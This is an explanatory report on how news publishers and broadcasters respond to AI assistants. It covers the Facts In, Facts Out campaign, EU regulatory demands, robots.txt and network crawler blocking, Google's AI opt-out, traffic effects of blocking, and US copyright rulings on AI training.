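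"Fair recognition" is vaguer. The text doesn't mention money, and a company could say that a clear credit is enough. Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out*, an account of a conference session with speakers from the EBU and Radio France, presents the principle as a call to "recognize and compensate" journalism. If it does mean payment, a company would have to agree on a flat fee or measure how much each outlet contributes to its answers. Outsiders can often learn that a contract exists but seldom how much it pays, and the campaign offers no measure of a fair price. The vagueness may be useful to a coalition that includes both newspapers funded by sales and broadcasters funded by public money.

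Accuracy and sourcing are much easier to check, because most of the evidence is on the screen. To comply, an assistant would have to link each claim to a page that supports it, name an outlet only if it had used that outlet's page, and compare quotations with the retrieved text before showing them. Searching the text for a quotation's exact words takes little computing power, and it would have caught the two quotations that Perplexity invented about the Birmingham strike.

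Finding the *original* source is harder because when twenty sites rewrite one broadcaster's scoop, the search may return a rewrite with no credit to the broadcaster. A strict reading of the principle would also rule out answers drawn only from a model's parameters, so the assistant would have to search before answering any news question, or decline to answer.

To improve plurality, a company could adjust its search ranking so that answers don't rely on one or two outlets, and index more local and non-English sources. Researchers can count how often an assistant cites each outlet over many questions, as the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, has done, though citations include only the sources the assistant displays. The campaign doesn't say what a properly diverse mix would be. It might follow audience size, political balance or geography, and each would give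 a different result.

A company could meet the wording of a request for dialogue by attending meetings, without changing its product. Unless the two sides published the standards they agreed on, outsiders would know that the meetings had happened but not whether they had led to anything.

### Who has endorsed the principles

The EBU says "thousands of public and private news media" have joined the initiative. The EBU is counting the members of the associations behind the initiative, not separate signatures. WAN-IFRA alone represents 18,000 publications through its national associations. The other early endorsers were FIPP, the North American Broadcasters Association, the Asia-Pacific Broadcasting Union, which has more than 250 members, and Alianza Informativa Latinoamericana, an alliance of 22 television stations.

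Individual organisations can endorse the campaign by emailing it and sharing their logo. The organisers also ask them to circulate the EBU and BBC study and to seek talks with regulators and technology companies. Endorsers don't have to block crawlers or turn down licensing deals, so a broad coalition is easy to assemble but puts little pressure on AI companies. SPUR, which has over 80 members in more than 20 countries, including Radio France, asks for somewhat more practical work.

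### What the EBU asked of governments in 2026

The campaign relies on persuasion, but the EBU has also increasingly sought regulation. In September 2025, the EBU (2025) urged the European Commission to revise the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the largest platforms, to take account of generative AI. *Public broadcasters urge EU gatekeeper rules to be extended to smart TVs* (Ferrari, 2025) reports that in November an EBU representative called for those duties to cover connected televisions and virtual assistants. In January 2026, the EBU asked the Commission to assess AI's risks to media freedom and pluralism in its annual rule of law report.

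In 2026 the EBU has focused mainly on the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU's basic law on broadcasting and video, which the Commission is preparing to revise. On 30 April the EBU (2026) published five priorities for the revision, including mandatory rules on "prominence". Prominence rules require device makers and platforms to put certain services where people can easily find them, such as on the first screen of a smart television.

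In June, the EBU's director general, Noel Curran, explained how prominence rules should apply to AI (Curran, 2026, *It's time to get prominence right*). The obligation would be binding, with real consequences for companies that ignore it. AI assistants would have to cite public broadcasters' content, attribute it and link back to it. Search and recommendation systems would have to actively bring that content to people's attention, but could use it only with the broadcasters' consent. Curran accepted that commercial agreements have their place, but argued that broadcasters are on "unstable ground" when access to accurate information depends on the goodwill of private companies.

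Prominence is harder to apply to an assistant than to a television. A regulator can check whether a broadcaster's app is on a television's home screen. An assistant writes a new answer each time from its search results, so a law would have to specify how often a public broadcaster should appear and for which questions. Curran left such detail to the EU's member states. Requirements to cite and link would be simpler to write into law, because they would apply only when the assistant has used a broadcaster's page.

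In July, at a side event of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the EBU called for "concrete, and enforceable accountability" from AI companies, including for the accuracy of AI-generated news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) also lists the formal requests that the EBU and its partners made there. The EBU's formal request was milder than its public call. It asked the Dialogue to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in national AI governance, which would not by itself oblige AI companies to do anything. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation made the toughest request, that developers prove their systems safe for children before release.

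The EBU has been less keen on AI rules that bind its own members. In June, it and other media groups asked the Commission to narrow the labelling duties in its draft guidelines on the AI Act. They objected that the draft defined deepfakes so broadly that trusted media would have to put AI labels on far too much of their output, according to the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026). The complaint may be justified, since audiences learn nothing from a label that appears on everything. But the EBU is asking AI companies for more transparency while seeking to exempt broadcasters from some of the same requirements.

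### Reaching everyone while keeping control

Every household in Germany pays a fee for public broadcasting, which PPC Land puts at €18.36 a month. In return, the broadcasters have to serve every household, including those that now get their news from AI assistants. Public broadcasters have generally followed their audiences to new platforms. In an October speech, the EBU (2025) praised the Norwegian broadcaster NRK for making programmes for young people on TikTok.

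By the same reasoning, a public broadcaster belongs in ChatGPT, but an assistant rewrites the broadcaster's report and may get it wrong, whereas TikTok shows NRK's own video. IPPR's *Levelling the playing field* describes the BBC's position as a "seemingly impossible choice", because the BBC must meet audiences wherever they are, which is increasingly in spaces that technology companies own.

In April 2026, the regional German broadcaster WDR asked for both reach and control in a submission to its state parliament. WDR attached a joint paper by ARD (the network of regional public broadcasters that includes WDR), the national public broadcaster ZDF, and three associations of commercial media. The five organizations want full control over the use of their journalism in AI training and answers, along with payment and disclosure of how AI companies use it. They also want rules that guarantee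 them access to AI answers, prominence in them, and equal treatment.

These demands are compatible, since a broadcaster can want both a right to appear and a right to refuse. Together, though, they would leave an AI company with few choices. It would have to include a broadcaster that wanted to appear, pay it, and remove it on request. WDR also asks that AI systems use journalism in a way that is both "privileged" and free of discrimination, which would require someone to decide which outlets count as journalism.

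WDR also wants a new European right over the information that AI answer services take from journalism, whether text, audio or video. Copyright protects the wording of a report but not the facts in it, and AI assistants mostly use the facts. The proposal would protect those too, but this is in tension with the purpose of public broadcasting, which is for people to learn the facts and pass them on. The right would apply only to AI answer services, so newspapers and private citizens could still repeat what WDR reported.

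### Open access, conditions or refusal

Kai Gniffke, a former chair of ARD, argued that public-service content should be part of AI training data because the public funds ARD and because false news and hate speech are common online. Europe's text and data mining exception lets others automatically analyse works unless the owner opts out. Hartung reports in *Urheberrechte bei KI-Einsatz unzureichend geschützt*, an April 2025 article, that ARD and ZDF had not opted out at that time. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, had opted out, and some of ARD's directors disagreed with Gniffke and wanted to do the same.

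D64 (2026), a German civil-society group that works on digital policy, makes a broader version of the argument. It wants ZDF to release its historical archives and all its information content under free licences unless there are strong reasons not to. Free licences usually let anyone reuse a work, in many cases including AI companies.

Hartung objects that open access strengthens companies that weaken traditional media and that it harms the rest of the creative sector. The second objection seems strong, because an AI company that gets reliable public-service news for free has less reason to buy a licence from a newspaper that covers the same events. By allowing open access, a broadcaster also gives up its means of insisting on accurate attribution.

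ARD has since moved towards letting AI companies use its content only under certain conditions. According to the EBU's *AI, Strategy and Public Media* (2025), by May 2025 ARD was building a "public service AI ecosystem" so that other companies' AI products would present its content accurately. In April 2026 it signed the joint demand for full control and payment. Some of its stations may already be blocking AI crawlers. Lumina (2026), a vendor's blog post and therefore weak evidence, found that four ARD stations kept more up-to-date lists of blocked AI crawlers than other media in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

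Conditional access appeals to broadcasters because a contract can require links, limit how much text an assistant reproduces, and allow audits. But it works only if broadcasters can credibly threaten to refuse access, since an AI company has little reason to accept conditions on content it can take anyway.

*Some suggestions to improve robots.txt*, a paper by BBC staff Needham and O'Hanlon, cites the BBC's policy that scraping its content without permission to train AI models is not in the public interest. The BBC says it would prefer a structured agreement with technology companies, but it has also tried to block their crawlers, and in 2025 it threatened legal action against Perplexity. In May 2025 the Swiss broadcaster SRG SSR and Finland's Yle were also exploring ways to block or regulate crawlers.

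Refusing AI companies access to its content protects a broadcaster from some misuse, but it also disadvantages the audience. IPPR found that the BBC was missing from ChatGPT's answers and wrote that this "comes at a cost to the public", in a January 2026 press release reprinted in Caithness Business' *Should the BBC allow greater access to its news content* (2026). IPPR recommends collective licences and public funding for an AI news service led by the BBC, but it doesn't conclude that the BBC should open its site to everyone.

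Swedish Radio already offers a similar but smaller service, an AI news chatbot that runs on the EBU's Neo software. A broadcaster can correct and improve its own chatbot without asking anyone's permission. But it still has to persuade people to use the chatbot, and those who are content with ChatGPT may never try it.

### Payment and accuracy can pull apart

Facts In : Facts Out asks for consent, payment and accuracy together, but these demands can conflict. If a broadcaster withholds its reports because an AI company won't pay, the assistant may give the public worse information by relying on an older or less careful source. An AI company can fairly ask how it can report the news correctly without access to the best reporting. Payment could also reduce plurality if companies favour the few outlets they have contracts with.

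Commercial newspapers could lose even more visits if AI assistants improve, because an accurate, well-sourced answer gives readers less reason to open the article. A public broadcaster that doesn't sell advertising can welcome such an answer, provided that people know where the information came from.

The campaigners reply that good answers depend on good journalism, which somebody has to pay for. Vincent Peyregne, WAN-IFRA's chief executive, said in InPublishing's *News providers worldwide extend invitation to join FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* that if assistants take in facts from trusted news providers, "then facts must come out at the other end". He called the campaign an invitation to collaborate and said it was not about blame. WDR similarly argues that AI systems need edited, trustworthy sources to reduce their errors as fakes and propaganda flood the internet.

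The evidence partly supports this reply. In the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, most wrong answers came from searches that missed the right page, which authorised access to more news sites should help with. But access alone didn't prevent misquotation in the EBU's study, for which many broadcasters had lifted their blocks. AI companies can fix many such faults without a licence by checking quotations and links against the pages their assistants have already retrieved.

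## Does blocking crawlers keep news out of AI systems?

A broadcaster can insist on conditions only if it can also refuse, usually by blocking the AI company's crawlers. Blocking only partly keeps news out of AI systems. The large AI companies' training crawlers mostly follow a site's request to stay out, but some assistants open blocked pages when a user asks about them, and the same news can reach AI systems through other websites. Large publishers that block crawlers may also lose some human readers, at least for a while.

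### Reading a robots.txt file

A newspaper that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search answers, but not in OpenAI's training data, could place this file at the root of its website:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
```

The first line names GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. In the second, a slash on its own stands for every page on the site, so GPTBot should fetch nothing. The next two lines allow OAI-SearchBot, which builds ChatGPT's search index, to fetch every page. In the last group, the asterisk stands for all crawlers the file hasn't named, which should stay out of the archive but may read everything else.

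A crawler named in this file follows only the group that names it, so OAI-SearchBot may read the archive, even though the last line seems to close it to everyone. Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which the file doesn't name, may copy every article outside the archive for training. To block all AI training crawlers, the newspaper would have to name each one and keep the list up to date, or block every crawler except the search engines it names. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compiled a list of 63 AI bots and found that the reputable news sites in their sample named 15.5 of them on average.

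A crawler obeys a robots.txt file only if its operator programs it to. If it requests a forbidden article anyway, the newspaper's server will normally send the page, as it would to any reader. The format dates from 1994, when website owners needed a way to guide cooperative bots, and the current standard, RFC 9309, includes the sentence "These rules are not a form of access authorization." The Really Simple Licensing standard, which lets publishers add payment terms to robots.txt, has the same weakness.

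A publisher can go further and program its server to refuse certain crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the names of AI bots, and 16.9% of the reputable news sites refused both ClaudeBot and a second Anthropic bot. But these servers identified crawlers only by name, so a crawler that gave the name of an ordinary browser would have got the article. Refusing too broadly can also backfire, because if a server returns a "forbidden" or "not found" error when a crawler requests robots.txt itself, the standard allows the crawler to assume that the site has no restrictions.

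### How many news sites block, and which crawlers obey

Blocking has spread quickly among established news sites. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites in the same study blocked at least one AI crawler. By May 2025, nearly 60% did, and more than half blocked GPTBot. Publishers that name an AI crawler nearly always block it from the entire site, although the format lets them block it from only some sections.

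Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a lower rate in September 2025, when 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets refused GPTBot. The two results are compatible because this sample also includes many partisan and unreliable outlets, which rarely block. Among outlets rated highly for factual reporting, the rate was 55.4%. News sites block far more than the web as a whole. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of leading sites of all kinds refuse AI crawlers by name, and another 27.2% refuse all bots without singling out AI. Zyte sells web-scraping services, so it has an interest in how open the web appears.

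Publishers block bots that fetch pages for users less often than they block training crawlers. In the first half of 2026, 9% of European websites and 26% of North American websites blocked Claude-User, the bot that opens pages for people using Claude, according to TollBit figures reported by PPC Land (2026). TollBit sells publishers tools for monitoring and charging AI bots.

TollBit also publishes the most widely cited figures on disobedience:

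| Period | What TollBit counted | Share that ignored robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Requests from AI bots | 13.26% |
| October–December 2025 | Page scrapes by AI bots | 30% |
| January–June 2026 | Identified page-fetching bots, on European sites | About 15% |

The 2025 figures, from TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) and Digiday, are up steeply from about 3.3% in an earlier period. The 2026 figure is about half as high, but it covers one type of bot in one region and seems to count bots instead of requests, so it doesn't show that disobedience has fallen.

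TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a violation, even if the bot's operator has said publicly that robots.txt may not apply to it, as OpenAI has for ChatGPT-User. In December 2025, OpenAI removed its wording about that bot's compliance. Google took a similar position in March 2026 for a new bot, Google-Agent. In the 2026 data, ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt named it.

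Training crawlers have a better record of obeying robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite 2025 findings by Liu and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta respected the file. Kim and colleagues found only moderate compliance among AI bots in general, partly because impostors were using well-known crawlers' names. The evidence suggests that robots.txt usually blocks GPTBot but often fails to block ChatGPT-User.

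A newspaper that refuses all of OpenAI's bots gives up its place in ChatGPT's search answers, but ChatGPT may still open its pages when a user asks for them.

### How blocked news gets in anyway

Many publishers blocked crawlers after AI companies already had their articles. Common Crawl, a public archive that has been copying parts of the web since 2008, is one of the main sources of training data. Filtered versions of it made up more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and for Meta's first Llama models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text from the archive that developers use for training. More than 20% of its text from before 2024 came from sites that, by August 2025, blocked Common Crawl from those pages. This figure covers all kinds of educational text, not only news, but old news articles in the archive are just as available.

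AI companies can also get new articles by downloading Common Crawl's archive, without sending their own crawlers to a newspaper's site. A publisher that refuses GPTBot but forgets the archive's crawler, CCBot, may therefore still be supplying articles to AI companies through the archive. In the May 2025 data, somewhat fewer reputable news sites refused CCBot than GPTBot.

A publisher's own settings can't keep AI crawlers away from syndicated copies of its articles, because a robots.txt file applies only to the site that hosts it. A news agency may block every AI crawler while hundreds of newspapers publish its reports on sites that allow them all. The agency could require its customers to block crawlers too, but it would have to check each one.

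Other companies copy web pages and sell the text or search results. Digiday reports that some of their bots imitate human visitors to avoid detection. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) opens with a section on these scrapers and on proxy networks, which can hide where a request comes from. The AI company that buys the text may never see the publisher's refusal. TollBit counted one AI visit for every 31 human visits in late 2025, up from one for every 50 that spring, but it probably missed many of the disguised visits.

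Users can also bring articles into training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe how a site might refuse GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User. If the assistant fetches an article during a conversation and the company later trains a model on its users' conversations, the article can become training data, depending on how carefully the company filters the chats. The same can happen without a crawler when a subscriber pastes an article into a chatbot.

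When a publisher blocks crawlers, AI systems probably get its current news mainly from other outlets' reports. If a broadcaster reveals that the finance minister is resigning, other outlets can report it in their own words within the hour, and an assistant can read their versions. In the February 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 hardly ever linked to the BBC but still answered most questions about its articles correctly. It may have answered some by ruling out wrong options or using background knowledge, but it evidently found much of the BBC's news elsewhere.

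Blocking crawlers protects a publisher's wording much better than its facts. Many other sites will report the result of yesterday's vote, but it is hard to lawfully get a long investigation or a columnist's style from them. When a publisher of mostly routine news blocks crawlers, it gives up links and credit but deprives the AI company of very little.

### Leaving Google's AI summaries

Until 2026, publishers couldn't keep their articles out of Google's AI Overviews without losing or damaging their ordinary search listings, since Googlebot supplies both.

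In January 2026, Google announced in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was exploring a specific opt-out for these features. Google began testing one on British sites in June, when the UK regulator required such a control. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*, reports that the worldwide release began on 31 August. The setting is in Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners.

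| Control | What it keeps out | Drawback or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing Googlebot in robots.txt | New copies of the site's pages, for any purpose | The site drops out of ordinary search |
| "nosnippet" tag | Text in AI Overviews | The ordinary listing loses its description too |
| Google-Extended in robots.txt | Training of Gemini models, and answers in the Gemini app | Doesn't affect AI Overviews or AI Mode |
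| Search Console setting | AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover | Doesn't affect training; applies to a whole property |

A publisher that wants to leave both Google's AI search features and its model training therefore has to use the last two controls together. Search Console includes sites by default, according to PPC Land. Excluding a site removes its links as well as its text from the AI features. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that the choice won't affect a site's ranking in other search results.

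The setting still lets Googlebot copy the pages for ordinary search, so the publisher has to trust Google to keep them out of its AI answers. That is much better than what publishers had before, and since the UK requirement is binding, Google has a legal reason to keep its promise there.

British publishers' main complaint is that the setting covers too much. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association, quoted by Abu-Fadel, objects that a publisher must leave all of Google's AI search features or none of them. A newspaper can't, for example, leave AI Overviews but stay in Discover's AI features. Opting out might also remove it from some Top Stories carousels, which it doesn't regard as an AI feature. NewzDash, which sells tools for tracking publishers' visibility, found that Google put the carousel inside an AI Overview for 15.5% of the trending US searches that showed Top Stories,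 and 17.5% of those in the UK. The head of NewzDash expects publishers that opt out to disappear from those carousels. Google hadn't confirmed this when Southern reported it, and NewzDash hadn't published its sample size or dates.

Google has recently given publishers better data on what they might lose. On 1 December, it added clicks and click-through rates from AI Overviews and AI Mode to its reports (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). Google says that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked a small, unrepresentative group of sites and did not find a higher rate at most of them. All of the sites appeared in AI features more often in the later of two periods,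 but the click-through rate from those features fell at most of them.

Publishers still can't use the new data to work out how many readers they have lost to AI summaries. For example, a report might show that 50 people clicked a link in an AI Overview, but it can't show that another 200 would have clicked an ordinary link if the summary hadn't answered their question.

Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reports on a site that opted out of those features and estimated from the result that they had been supplying about 21% of its Google clicks. The site's ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it left, which would reduce the net loss. Another site could get quite a different result. The experiment also couldn't show what would happen if AI summaries vanished altogether, because Google can still write them from competitors'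 pages when one site leaves.

The opt-out may not give publishers much leverage, perhaps mainly because they would find it hard to act together. A newspaper that leaves by itself loses links, and readers still see an answer above its listing. If most newspapers left together, the summaries would get noticeably worse, but each newspaper would be tempted to return and collect the remaining clicks. Competition researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies, whom Southern cites, argue that an opt-out neither protects publishers' business models nor gives them a meaningful choice. Davies was a Google engineer until 2022. David Buttle of the publishers' coalition SPUR suspects that Google is deliberately sending just enough traffic to keep publishers in its AI products voluntarily, without having to pay them.

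### Blocking and charging at the network

Publishers can also use a company such as Cloudflare to block crawlers. Requests for pages on the publisher's site then reach Cloudflare first. Cloudflare can check whether a bot that identifies itself as GPTBot comes from one of the internet addresses OpenAI has published, and look for signs that an apparently human visitor is a bot. If Cloudflare blocks the request, the bot gets an error message instead of the article.

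In July 2026 Cloudflare sorted AI bots into search, training and agent categories, according to PPC Land. The agent category covers bots that act for a person in real time, such as ChatGPT-User or an AI model operating a browser.

From 15 September, Cloudflare's default setting for new customers' sites blocks bots in its agent and training categories from any page with advertisements. Cloudflare reasons that publishers place advertisements for people to see, so a bot that might replace a person shouldn't get the page. The default closes the gap left by ChatGPT-User's exemption from robots.txt, but it also stops ChatGPT from opening a publisher's article when a user asks for it.

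Crawlers that serve several purposes are harder to handle. Under the July policy, Cloudflare applies the strictest rule that fits any of a crawler's purposes. It gave Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot as examples of crawlers that a customer would block by blocking training. Customers could opt out of the change, and it would have been reckless for a newspaper that depends on Google not to do so. Cloudflare argues that companies should run separate crawlers for search, agents and training. Companies have some reason to take seriously its threat to treat their bots as untrusted, because so many sites use Cloudflare.

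Network blocking still depends on recognising the bot. The security firm DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten in (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome sells bot protection, and its sample wasn't limited to news sites or to Cloudflare's customers. Even so, the result suggests that a disguised scraper will get into most sites.

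A network that can block AI crawlers can also charge their operators for access. Cloudflare began testing this in 2025 as "pay per crawl". A publisher set a price per request, and a crawler that hadn't agreed to pay received the error code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price. The crawler could then repeat the request with an agreement to pay. TollBit similarly redirects AI bots from a publisher's pages to its own paywall, and reported that hits on this paywall rose by about 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025. A hit means that a bot reached the paywall, whether or not anyone paid.

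Charging per visit is a crude way to price news, because a crawler may copy an article once and the AI company may then use it in one answer or in a million. In July 2026 Cloudflare moved towards paying publishers when an AI company uses their content to generate an answer. This follows an article's value more closely, but publishers can't check usage in their own server logs, as they can with visits, because only the AI company knows what went into an answer. Another problem with both models is that AI companies can often get the same facts elsewhere for free.

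### Does blocking cost publishers readers?

*The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) is the most careful attempt to measure how blocking AI crawlers affects a news site's traffic. The first version, from December 2025, reported that blocking reduced large publishers' total monthly visits by 23% and their human visits by 14%. The April 2026 revision, which uses weekly data, estimates a drop of about 7% within six weeks. Such a large revision is a reason to treat any one of these figures with caution.

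Zhao and Berman's main analysis covers 30 large news sites, including those of CNN, the New York Times, the BBC and the Guardian. They used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file to find the week in which it first blocked an AI crawler. Twenty-four of the sites did so, mostly in the second half of 2023. They compared each group of blockers with the sites that hadn't yet blocked, because traffic to all news sites rises and falls with elections, wars and holidays. Economists call this method staggered difference-in-differences, "staggered" because the sites blocked at different times.

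For sites that first blocked in week *g*, the estimated effect in a later week *t* is:

ATT(g, t) = E[Y(t) − Y(g−1) | G = g] − E[Y(t) − Y(g−1) | G > t]

Y(t) is the logarithm of a site's visits in week *t*, and G is the week the site first blocked crawlers. E[…] is the average over the sites that meet the condition after the vertical bar. The first half of the formula is the average change among blockers since the last week before their block. The second half is the average change over the same weeks among sites that still hadn't blocked in week *t*, including those that never did. ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated", which here means the effect of blocking on the sites that chose to block. Zhao and Berman then average the results over all groups and weeks.

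Suppose several newspapers block AI crawlers in the first week of October. Six weeks later, their visits have fallen by 10%, while visits to newspapers that haven't blocked crawlers have fallen by 3%. The method attributes the 3% to factors affecting all the newspapers and the remaining 7 percentage points to blocking. In logarithms, the difference is ln(0.90) − ln(0.97) = −0.075, so the blockers have about 7.2% fewer visits than they would have had without blocking, which is very close to what Zhao and Berman found.

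They ran the analysis on three sources of traffic data. Converted from logarithms into percentages, the results are:

| Traffic data | Estimated effect of blocking | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb (estimated total visits) | −7.1% | −13.1% to −0.7% |
| Semrush (aims to filter out bots) | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore (panel of US households, desktop only) | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

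The Comscore estimate is the most relevant one for publishers because it counts only people. A fall in SimilarWeb's data alone might have meant that fewer bots were visiting, which would not hurt publishers. The Comscore estimate is similar in size to SimilarWeb's but too imprecise to rule out no effect. It also depends on the statistical method. Under a variant called synthetic difference-in-differences, the estimated fall is only about 2%, with a wide margin of error.

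Zhao and Berman tested their result in several ways. Before the blocking began, traffic to the sites that blocked had followed the same trend as traffic to the other sites, and a recent drop in a site's traffic didn't predict blocking. When they assigned false blocking dates at random, they found no systematic fall in traffic. They also checked for other changes to robots.txt made at the same time, and found none at 19 of the 24 publishers.

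These checks make a statistical accident less likely, but they can't fully correct for publishers having chosen to block. The method assumes that, without the block, these publishers' traffic would have moved in line with everyone else's. But a newspaper that blocks AI crawlers may be tightening its paywall or changing its strategy in the same month, and robots.txt wouldn't necessarily show that. Because all three data sources cover the same sites over the same weeks, their agreement supports the claim that traffic fell but provides little evidence of why.

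The speed of the effect, a loss of 7% within six weeks, is also hard to explain. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI answers mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of visiting its site. But blocking a training crawler can't change a model that already exists, and a company may take months to train and release the next one. Blocking the bots that fetch pages live could act faster, but assistants that searched the web were new in 2023, and Zhao and Berman note that AI products sent publishers little traffic before May 2024.

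The longer-term effect is unclear. The estimates stay negative beyond the first six weeks but are no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. The loss may fade, or the comparison may become too weak to detect it, since only six of the 30 sites never blocked crawlers and the others leave the comparison group as each starts blocking.

Smaller publishers may not lose traffic by blocking crawlers. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, the estimated effect was about −7% for the top 50, −3% for the next 50, and +2% for the other 400, although none of these estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. The main analysis stops before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, and many more people now get news from AI products. Blocking could reduce traffic more today because assistants send more readers to the sites they cite, or less if their answers keep people from visiting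 the sites they use.

Even if the 7% loss of traffic is real, it might be worth accepting. Zhao and Berman point out that a publisher may give up some traffic now to strengthen its position in later licensing talks. Some publishers' robots.txt files are consistent with that strategy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, Bild, Le Monde and several others block the popular AI crawlers but allow those of OpenAI, with which they have licensing agreements.

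## What have courts decided about AI companies' use of news?

Many publishers that couldn't keep their articles out of AI systems have sued. By early December 2026, judges had settled few of the questions that matter most to the news industry. No American court appears to have ruled on whether a company may train a general-purpose model on newspaper articles without permission. European courts have mostly accepted training unless the owner has validly opted out, and an adviser to the EU's highest court agrees. But he also thinks a chatbot's answers can infringe publishers' rights.

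Reports that a publisher has "won" often refer to an early stage of a case. A company sued in the United States can ask the judge to dismiss the lawsuit at the outset. The judge assumes the publisher's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so a publisher that gets past this step hasn't yet proved its allegations. Later, either side can ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides without a trial because the important facts aren't in dispute. A settlement ends a case without a ruling and binds only the parties.

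### Three uses of one article

An AI company may copy a broadcaster's article to train a model and again when its assistant retrieves it to answer a question. The answer may then repeat the article or misstate it. Each of these four acts raises a separate legal question.

A court could allow AI companies to copy material to train their models but forbid them to copy it when they retrieve it to answer a question. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, proposed roughly this division to a New York court in October 2026, arguing that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably lawful but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

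AI companies' most common defence is that copyright doesn't cover facts. A broadcaster can't stop anyone from reporting that the finance minister resigned, but it can object if someone copies its three-paragraph description of the scene outside the ministry. The defence works well for an answer that gives only the facts, but less well for training and retrieval, because the software copies the whole article, including its wording, before it produces anything. American companies rely mainly on fair use to defend those copies.

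### The four fair use factors

Fair use is the US rule that permits some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors:

| Factor | What the judge asks | How it might apply to a news archive |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Does the copier do something new with the work, or serve the same purpose? Is the use commercial? | Learning patterns of language from old articles looks new. Telling people today's news is what the newspaper does. |
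| Nature of the work | Is it creative or factual, published or unpublished? | Published factual reports favour the AI company. Columns and criticism get more protection. |
| Amount copied | How much did the copier take, and did the purpose require it? | Companies take whole articles, often by the million, but may show users very little of them. |
| Effect on the market | Does the use reduce the value of the work or compete with it? | Publishers point to lost readers and lost licence fees. |

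Judges usually give the most weight to purpose and market effect, which can outweigh the amount copied, as two older rulings show. Both came from the federal appeals court that covers New York, where most of the news cases are. In 2015 the court allowed Google to scan millions of whole books for a search tool that showed users only snippets. In 2018 it ruled against TVEyes, a monitoring service that recorded television news and let customers watch clips up to ten minutes long, because the clips deprived Fox News of income. Training a model is more like the book search, while an assistant that retrieves an article and retells it at length is closer to TVEyes.

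Under the fourth factor, publishers argue that each unpaid use costs them a licence fee, and they can point to contracts in which AI companies pay for news. The companies reply that this argument is circular, because they would owe a fee only if the use weren't fair. Judges have disagreed with each other on this point in rulings on books and legal texts.

### Rulings on books and legal texts

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup in California ruled in a lawsuit several authors had brought against Anthropic. He found that training Claude on their books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. Anthropic could also scan printed books it had bought, but it had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies, whatever it did with them afterwards. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, so Alsup didn't decide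 whether that would be lawful. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the claims over pirated books. Because the settlement covered piracy, it is a poor guide to the price of lawfully obtained text.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also in California, ruled for Meta against 13 authors, but mainly because they had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, since a model can produce an enormous number of works that compete with the originals. Alsup had rejected this theory, which lawyers call market dilution, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors. Both judges, however, refused to treat lost licence fees for training as market harm.

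The market dilution argument may help newspapers less than novelists. A model can write any number of recipes, travel guides and product reviews from its training alone, but it has to retrieve recent articles to compete with a newspaper on current events. Most of the harm then comes from copying those articles, not from the earlier training. A newspaper's evidence of lost readers may therefore be more useful against an AI search product than against the training of the model behind it.

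The only American appeals court to rule on AI training so far found against the AI company. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of legal points, called headnotes. A startup called ROSS Intelligence asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then trained its own legal search tool on material derived from the headnotes. Judge Stephanos Bibas largely refused to decide the case without a trial in 2023, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and found for Thomson Reuters, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* explains. Unlike the two Californian judges, Bibas counted harm to a possible market for AI training data.

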